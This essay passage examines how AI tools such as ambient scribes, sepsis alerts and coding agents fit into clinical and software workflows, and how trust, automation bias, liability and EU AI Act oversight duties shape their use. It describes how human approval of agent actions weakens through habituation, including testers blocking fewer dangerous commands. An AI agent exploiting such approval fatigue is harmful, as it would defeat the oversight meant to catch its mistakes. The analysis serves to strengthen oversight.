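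In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, trained observers timed nine clinicians in Singapore over 169 consultations. This measures working time more directly than record system logs, which show when a note is open. With the scribe, documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes a visit, but the total time per patient did not change significantly. Clinicians also spent more of the visit looking at the patient (77% of the time, up from 70%), which may be worth as much as the time saved on documentation.

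Simulations suggest larger savings in documentation time than doctors achieve in practice. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, documentation fell from 36% to 11% of a simulated visit. But the visits were not significantly shorter, and reviewing and editing the notes took up part of the time saved.

Reviews give different estimates of the average effect on documentation time. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* cites a reduction of 0.72 standard deviations (0.45 to 0.99). *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, another 2026 review, estimates a reduction of 0.24 standard deviations, with an interval that runs from a large reduction to a moderate increase. The individual trials are a better guide, and most suggest a saving of minutes a day.

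Doctors may also value scribes because they make work feel less demanding. In the trial with 238 physicians, those who used DAX saved hardly any time, yet their self-rated task load fell by about 40 points on a scale of 0 to 400 compared with usual care. With Nabla, it fell by about 32 points, with an interval that just includes zero. Perhaps checking a draft is less tiring than reconstructing a conversation from memory. But the physicians knew whether they had a scribe, so their ratings may partly reflect what they expected of it.

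Estimates of the time a scribe saves should also count the time colleagues spend reading the notes. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarises a study with the two results in its title. If a scribe saves its user 0.8 minutes on a note, as in Singapore, but four colleagues each take 15 seconds longer to read it, the hospital loses 0.2 minutes overall, although the doctor who uses the scribe sees only the gain.

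Mistakes add to the work of checking. Physicians in the 238-person trial reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) gives an example from a preprint by Fox and colleagues, who tested three commercial scribes on 142 consultations. In one simulated visit, a clinician suggested a thumb splint, then chose a wrist brace instead. The AI's note recorded the thumb splint as applied. Such an error looks plausible on the page, so the doctor can catch it only by remembering the visit, which gets harder if they leave all the notes until the evening.

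### Software development

In programming, too, AI can use an existing step or add a new one. Many software teams already test each change automatically and have a colleague review it before adding it to the shared code. An AI agent can submit its work through this process as a programmer would. But an agent that asks for permission before every command adds a new step to programmers' work.

Users of Claude Code approve nearly all requests for single actions but reject many plans, which resemble the design discussions that programmers already have. Experienced users also turn off step-by-step approval more often than new users do, as one would expect if people drop an added step that rarely helps them.

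Reviewing an AI agent's work may take more time than answering its permission requests. In a hypothetical case, an agent makes a change that would take a programmer an hour, and its work is usable 70% of the time. Thirty permission requests at ten seconds each take five minutes, and reviewing the result takes 15. The average net gain is 60 × 0.7 − (5 + 15) = 22 minutes. Removing the requests raises it to 27 minutes. If a colleague does the review instead, the programmer gains 37 minutes even with the requests, but the colleague loses 15. A team whose members all submit more code because of AI can therefore end up with a queue of unreviewed changes, even though each programmer saves time on the code they submit.

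### AI that needs no separate attention

Yang and colleagues wanted to avoid a parallel workflow. They noted that most decision-support tools had failed when they moved from the laboratory to the clinic, and that researchers mainly blamed a poor fit with clinicians' work, not poor predictions. Designers had assumed that doctors would recognise when they needed help, go to a computer and consult a separate system. In the heart-pump hospitals, senior doctors made most decisions on ward rounds or in corridors. They saw most cases as routine, and it was mainly their junior colleagues who used the computers.

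The hospitals held a weekly meeting about possible implants, with patient information on a screen or on paper. Yang and colleagues designed a program to prepare slides for this meeting from patient records, which staff otherwise did by hand. The top right corner of each patient's slide showed a small graph of the predicted chance of survival after an implant. Doctors could see the prediction without having to open anything, and staff would save time preparing the slides.

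The researchers borrowed the idea of "unremarkable computing" from earlier work on home technology, which held that a device should fit people's routines so naturally that they hardly notice it. Doctors could pass over the graph when the prediction matched their judgment, but if it didn't, everyone in the room would see the conflict, and the senior doctor might feel obliged to explain the decision. A nurse who had doubts could point to the graph instead of openly contradicting a surgeon.

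Yang and colleagues interviewed 17 clinicians at the three hospitals and showed the slides at two of the meetings. None of the clinicians objected to having a prediction on the slide. The researchers could not find out whether anyone would notice a conflict, because the hospitals did not allow slides about real patients. The clinicians had no opinions about invented patients, so the presentations ended in long silences and questions about the model. Some clinicians also thought a graph meant that an implant was pointless, while others thought the same graph meant the patient needed one immediately.

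The design depends on people ignoring the graph most of the time and noticing it when it matters. These aims conflict because people who get used to ignoring the graph keep ignoring it when its content changes. In the suicide-risk trial, clinicians seldom acted on a score that appeared only in a panel of the record. At one of the heart-pump hospitals, most people sat too far from the screen to read it.

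A program could compare the prediction with the team's provisional decision and enlarge the graph when they differ. But someone would have to enter the provisional decision before the meeting, which brings back some of the extra work. The hospital would also have to decide how large a difference justifies slowing the meeting.

When AI drafts a note, being unobtrusive can let errors through. A wrong sentence enters the patient's record if the doctor overlooks it, whereas the graph has no effect if overlooked. The easier a draft is to sign, the less there is to prompt the doctor to check it. A scribe could therefore mark the few statements that would do most harm if wrong, such as drugs, doses and treatments given, and ask the doctor to confirm them. This would add seconds to the doctor's work, but only for statements where a mistake matters. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health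 Care Professionals Interacting With AI* found little good evidence on how most other clinical tools affect workload, so hospitals would have to measure the effect of this step themselves.

Responsibility needs to be clear even when a tool fits well into the routine. Some AI systems question patients before a visit and summarise their answers. *Safety-First Framework for AI-Enabled Anamnesis in Head and Neck Surgery* (Vaira, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which clinicians' use of such summaries depended partly on how well the summaries fitted the routine and on who was responsible for warning signs. If a patient reports coughing blood on a Sunday evening and the clinic opens on Monday, someone has to be responsible for reading the summary in time.

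### When to run two routines for a while

A parallel workflow is a sensible way to test a tool before people depend on it, but a poor permanent arrangement. In silent testing, the AI processes real cases as they arrive, while staff work as usual without seeing its results. The organisation later compares those results with the staff's decisions and with what turned out to be true. The sepsis model was tested this way in three Boston-area hospitals.

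Silent testing can reveal problems that do not appear in past data. In the Thai clinics, it would have shown how many images the AI rejected and how long uploads took, before any patient had to make an extra journey. It cannot show how people will respond to the AI, because they never see its results during the test. Even if a model performs very well in silent testing, doctors may accept its mistakes, or it may require so much checking that nobody uses it.

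The test must also last long enough to include the cases that matter. If an AI makes no serious mistakes in n cases, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n (with 95% confidence), which is one in 100 after 300 cases. Tests for rare diseases need more cases because few of them contain the disease. Based on the MASAI figures, 1,000 mammograms contain about seven cancers. Even if the AI detected all seven, its true sensitivity could be as low as 65%.

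Tests with past cases can complement a silent run because they can include more of the difficult cases. In *Bridging the AI chasm in oncology*, Galiana-Bordera, Aquerreta-Escribano and colleagues (2026) had 46 clinicians assess past cancer cases on a web platform, first alone and then, at least 30 days later, with an AI's prediction, before showing them the true results. Of the clinicians, 93% found the platform easy to understand, and they rated the AI's effect on their workflow positively. But they were working in a separate program, on cases set aside for the test and without patients waiting, so these ratings are weak evidence of how the AI would fit into an ordinary day.

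After silent testing, an organisation can show staff the AI's results while keeping the old check. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study of 7,651 patients in Thailand, the AI gave its recommendations immediately, and specialists also reviewed every image as a safeguard. Running both checks takes more work than either alone, because the specialists save no time.

The organisation should therefore decide beforehand how long the double work will last, what results would justify ending it and which of the two routines will then stop. The Thai clinics, for example, might end the specialists' review of clear images once the number of serious cases missed by the AI was below an agreed limit, but keep it for images the AI could not assess. Without such a decision, nurses could spend years uploading each image to the AI and also emailing it to a specialist.

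## How acceptance changes with experience, errors and responsibility

Staff can leave a tool unused even when it fits into their working day, and they may come to rely on one they disliked at first. Much of their acceptance depends on what they expect from the tool, which mistakes they see it make and who takes the blame for them.

### What acceptance models predict

The technology acceptance model (TAM), from the 1980s, explains people's intention to use a system by how useful and easy to use they think it is. The Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT), from 2003, merges TAM with seven other models and adds two factors. Social influence is a person's belief that people who matter to them think they should use the system. Facilitating conditions are the training, equipment and technical support that make use possible. According to UTAUT, a doctor will intend to use the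 sepsis tool if it seems likely to catch cases earlier, takes little effort, has the backing of senior colleagues and comes with good support. That intention and the support then lead the doctor to use the tool.

*Determinants of Health Care Technology Adoption* (Thanthrige, Lu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 UTAUT studies with 20,723 participants. Perceived usefulness was the best predictor of intention to use the technology, with a coefficient of 0.304. People who were one standard deviation higher in perceived usefulness were about 0.3 standard deviations higher in intention, other factors being equal. The coefficients were 0.177 for ease of use, 0.167 for social influence and 0.105 for facilitating conditions.

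Intention predicted use with a coefficient of only 0.199. Multiplying this by 0.304, the coefficient between perceived usefulness and intention, gives 0.06, so a large difference in perceived usefulness goes with a tiny difference in use, at least through intention. Results also varied greatly between studies, so these averages may not fit any particular hospital.

*Acceptance of artificial intelligence clinical assistant decision support system* (2025), a study of a tool for preventing blood clots, cites UTAUT as explaining about 70% of the variation in intention and 50% of the variation in actual use. By comparison, a coefficient of 0.199 would account for about 4% of the variation in use if intention were the only predictor. The study measured acceptance by intention alone, so it could not show whether staff went on to use the tool.

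Yousafzai, Foxall and Pallister (2007), in *Technology acceptance*, found that most research on the technology acceptance model (TAM) linked people's intention to use a system to their own reports of using it. This link may only reflect people's tendency to give consistent answers. Turner, Kitchenham and colleagues (2010), in *Does the Technology Acceptance Model predict Actual Use?*, found that perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use were less likely than intention to correlate with actual use.

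The models also treat all use as success. They count a doctor who accepts every recommendation unread as a keen user, and a doctor whose hospital requires the tool will use it regardless of intention. The models are more helpful for finding out why staff are reluctant. *Attitudes, perceptions, and factors influencing the adoption of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 survey of health workers in Saudi Arabia, found that usefulness and ease of use strongly predicted intention to use AI, while social influence hardly mattered. Facilitating conditions seemed to work mainly by making AI look more useful and easier to use. If so, a demonstration on familiar cases may persuade staff better than an instruction from management.

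### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians usually want to understand an AI before they trust it. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 clinicians in Atlanta, most of them in intensive care or emergency medicine. Of these, 79% agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases their trust, while 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. The gap is weak evidence for Darla and colleagues' suggestion that trust depends on transparency rather than on assumed reliability, because the first statement is about what would raise trust and the second is about how good AI is now. In the same survey, 79% also agreed that over-reliance on AI puts patients at risk.

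Three quarters of the clinicians would trust AI with a stable patient on a ward, but only 44% would trust it with a critically ill one. Yet five clinicians discussing a case of septic shock were sceptical of AI for the simple early steps and more open to it for the harder decisions that followed. People may trust AI most when a mistake would do little harm, yet still find it most useful for decisions they are unsure about, though five interviews are too few to establish this.

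In the interviews, ten of 11 participants preferred a mock alert that they could opt into. The suicide-risk trial gives reason for caution here, because clinicians seldom acted on a score they were free to ignore. (The mock alerts also differed in several ways at once, so the preference may have had another cause.)

Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed 16 HIV clinicians a prototype that displayed a patient's risk of viral failure, meaning that treatment no longer keeps the virus suppressed. They report that clinicians wanted explanations most when the AI's estimate differed from their own, and one participant would open the explanation only in that case. Others wanted a breakdown of the risk every time so that they could act on it. For example, if homelessness accounted for much of a patient's risk, a social worker could look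 for housing.

Opening explanations only after a disagreement with the AI saves time, but it misses the mistakes that the person and the AI both make. Asking radiologists for their reasons only when they disagree with the AI has the same problem.

People also seem to find explanations more convincing when they match what they already believe. For *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 German heart specialists, nurses and other clinicians about three explanations of a single prediction. Twelve ranked the SHAP bar chart first, although seven had initially found part of it confusing. Ten remarked that it matched their clinical experience. Clinicians who trust an explanation because it confirms their beliefs will trust it just as easily when those beliefs are wrong.

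These wishes are a better guide to what clinicians will look at than to what will improve their decisions. In experiments, adding explanations to advice has made people only slightly more accurate, and no kind of explanation has proved reliably better than the others.

### From the first impression to habit

Users start to form trust in an AI system before they have much evidence about it. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. In one of them, by Nourani and colleagues, people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors than people who saw its weaknesses first, who tended to underestimate it. Explanations made people more confident without correcting either impression. A sales demonstration that shows only successes may therefore do lasting harm by leading users to rely on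 the system too much.

Visible errors can put people off even a good system. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people make or watch forecasts, such as how well business-school applicants would perform. Participants then chose whether to tie their bonus to an algorithm's future forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the person. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

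The "algorithm aversion" experiments did not show a general dislike of algorithms, despite the name. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that the 2015 paper is about the effect of seeing an algorithm err, although others cite it as evidence of how often people use algorithms at all. Their own paper reports that people preferred algorithmic to human judgement. The two findings are compatible if people start with high expectations and react strongly when they see an algorithm err.

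Staff usually decide case by case, though, instead of choosing once between an algorithm and a person. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) studied such decisions with 59 nurses and nine doctors from an online panel. Each participant read 21 short fictional cases, or vignettes, with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation. For each case, they accepted or rejected the recommendation, rated their trust from 1 to 7, and then learned whether the AI had been right. Ten of the 21 recommendations were right, including the first four, but the fifth and sixth were wrong.

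Average trust began at 5.04 in one group and 4.80 in the other, and had fallen to about 3.5 in both at the first wrong recommendation. Participants gave this rating before they learned that the advice was wrong, so either the recommendation must have looked implausible or the case itself made them less sure. After that, trust kept falling in one group and stayed roughly level in the other. The groups had different cases, and only the second had a time limit, so the experiment shows no typical pattern of recovery.

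Participants rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. They rejected 16% of the correct ones, including a few where they ran out of time. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.0, so participants could tell good advice from bad to some extent, and a response bias (c) of about −0.5, so they leaned towards accepting advice.

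Seeing the AI fail did not noticeably help participants catch its later mistakes. Going by the published counts, 41% accepted the first wrong recommendation, and participants accepted the ten later ones 51% of the time. The later cases may have been harder, so this doesn't prove that people became more lenient. Unlike in clinical work, the AI was wrong more than half the time, no patient was at risk, and nobody verified the participants' qualifications.

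Lost trust seems hard to recover. Choudhury and colleagues cite experiments by Rittenberg and colleagues in which trust sometimes fell even as a system became more reliable, and was hard to rebuild after people had used a poor one. Trust can also spread between systems. Romeo and Conti describe a study by Duan and colleagues in which people transferred their trust in one AI to another, which they seldom do with human colleagues. Hospital staff could therefore trust an X-ray tool too little or too much, depending on how well a sepsis alert had worked for them.

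With long use, habit can replace judgement. For example, people testing a programming agent blocked fewer dangerous commands after approving many harmless ones. Habit is also a problem when the software changes. Someone who has learned over a year which patients the sepsis tool gets wrong may keep checking those patients after an update causes it to make errors on different ones.

### Letting people adjust the output

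In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues paid participants for accurate forecasts and let them choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. This was true even when they could make only very small changes, and the size of the permitted change made little difference. They seemed to want some control over the result but to care less about how much they had. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) also lists a desire for agency among the causes of aversion.

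A later study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, only partly confirmed that control over a model's output reduces aversion, and the researchers reported problems reproducing the earlier work. The study again let online participants influence how the model's predictions entered the decision, and also tested letting them choose its inputs and training method. The effect is probably real in some settings, but its size is uncertain.

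Letting people adjust an algorithm's output improves results when the algorithm is better than the person and the person would otherwise refuse to use it. It does much less to correct a serious mistake. Suppose the sepsis tool displays 82% for a patient who has a virus, and the hospital treats anyone above 50%. A doctor who may move the figure by ten points can lower it only to 72%, so the patient still gets the wrong treatment. Having adjusted the figure, the doctor may also feel more responsible for the result and be more inclined to defend it. To correct a mistake this large, the doctor needs to be able to reject the recommendation.

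### Novices and experts

Experience only partly protects people from wrong advice. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
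| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, though they still misjudged more than half of the cases. A hospital that saw only the results from cases where the AI was right might therefore wrongly conclude that AI had made experience unnecessary.

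Experts may be better at noticing that something is wrong. In an exploratory analysis of the vignette experiment, the gap in trust between right and wrong advice was about 0.7 points larger among participants with more than ten years' experience. But noticing a problem doesn't always stop people from following advice. Romeo and Conti cite a study by Gaube and colleagues in which radiologists rated advice as poorer if it supposedly came from an AI, but still followed it.

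Experts can also err by accepting advice mainly when it matches their own view. Three studies in the review, including one of 124 police officers by Selten and colleagues, found little automation bias and attributed people's choices largely to this confirmation bias. An officer who accepts only advice they already agree with will avoid some of the AI's mistakes but miss advice that could have corrected their own.

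Knowledge of AI is separate from knowledge of the job. In a study of 9,000 people by Horowitz and Kahn, those who knew very little about AI were reluctant to use its advice on identifying aircraft. Those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those with the most knowledge relied on it most appropriately. The study compared different people, so it doesn't show what a training course would do, but a brief introduction to AI might make staff more confident before they get better at judging when to rely on it.

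### Working without AI after getting used to it

Experts may also perform worse without AI once they are used to having it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four centres in Poland that introduced an AI to mark possible growths on the video while a doctor examines a patient's bowel. It compares 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance.

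The fall in adenoma detection without AI may have a cause other than lost skill. The study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never used AI, so changes in the patients or working conditions could explain the fall. The centres' records included 1,382 examinations after AI was introduced, with and without AI, against 795 before, which suggests that doctors may have been busier. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it before. A change in patients or workload would explain this, although doctors who had become less attentive might also do worse with AI.

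Three months is a short time for experienced specialists to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's marks, and so searched less actively when there were none. A lapse in attention might disappear after a few days without AI, while a lost skill would need retraining. To distinguish the two, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then test both groups without it. Trainees would need a separate study, since they may never acquire the skill.

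### Blame for following and for overriding

Clinicians who sign prescriptions have more to lose from a mistake. In the HIV study, they were more sceptical of AI than support staff were, and they more often raised authority and liability. In *Artificial intelligence in primary care*, a review of 32 studies, Chan, Kirubaharan and colleagues (2026) also found that legal accountability was one of family doctors' concerns.

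Fear of blame can push people towards AI advice as well as away from it. A doctor who wanted only to avoid blame would follow a recommendation if

p × O > (1 − p) × F

where p is the chance that the advice is right, O is the blame for overriding right advice and F is the blame for following wrong advice. Suppose the doctor thinks a sepsis warning has a 40% chance of being right and that both mistakes would harm the patient equally. Overriding the warning is then better for the patient. But if O is twice as large as F, the expected blame is 0.8 for overriding and 0.6 for following, so the doctor has a selfish reason to follow advice that is probably wrong.

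Staff may well feel more pressure to accept an AI's warning when ignoring it would leave a record. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked people to act as jurors in a case about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. They were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had detected the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. A hospital that reviews only the cases in which staff overrode the AI would create the same pressure. Reviewing a sample of accepted recommendations as well would make the pressure more even.

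Reminding people that they are responsible doesn't seem to make them check an AI's recommendations more thoroughly. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues in which 93 people selected job candidates with the help of an AI dashboard. Telling them that the AI could make errors made them check its recommendations more thoroughly, but emphasising their responsibility made no significant difference. A reminder in an experiment is much weaker than the threat of a lawsuit, so real liability may have effects that this study could not detect.

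### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. Companies must also enable them to remain aware of the possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The nurses in the Thai eye clinics had no authority to overrule the AI when it rejected an image.

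Article 14's requirement on awareness of automation bias is modest. Participants in the vignette experiment knew that the AI made mistakes but still accepted half of its wrong advice. Kupfer and colleagues' result suggests that information about possible errors can at least prompt people to check. But a general warning in a training course might satisfy the wording of Article 14 without changing any decisions. According to a legal analysis cited by Romeo and Conti, the Act does not deal adequately with automation bias in decisions that people and AI make together.

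These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices.

A hospital could use the extra time to test whether the doctors overseeing its sepsis tool catch mistakes. It could give them past cases with known outcomes, including some the tool got wrong, and record how often they reject wrong advice and accept right advice. Repeating the test after six months of routine use would show whether their judgement had improved or they had only got used to agreeing with the tool.
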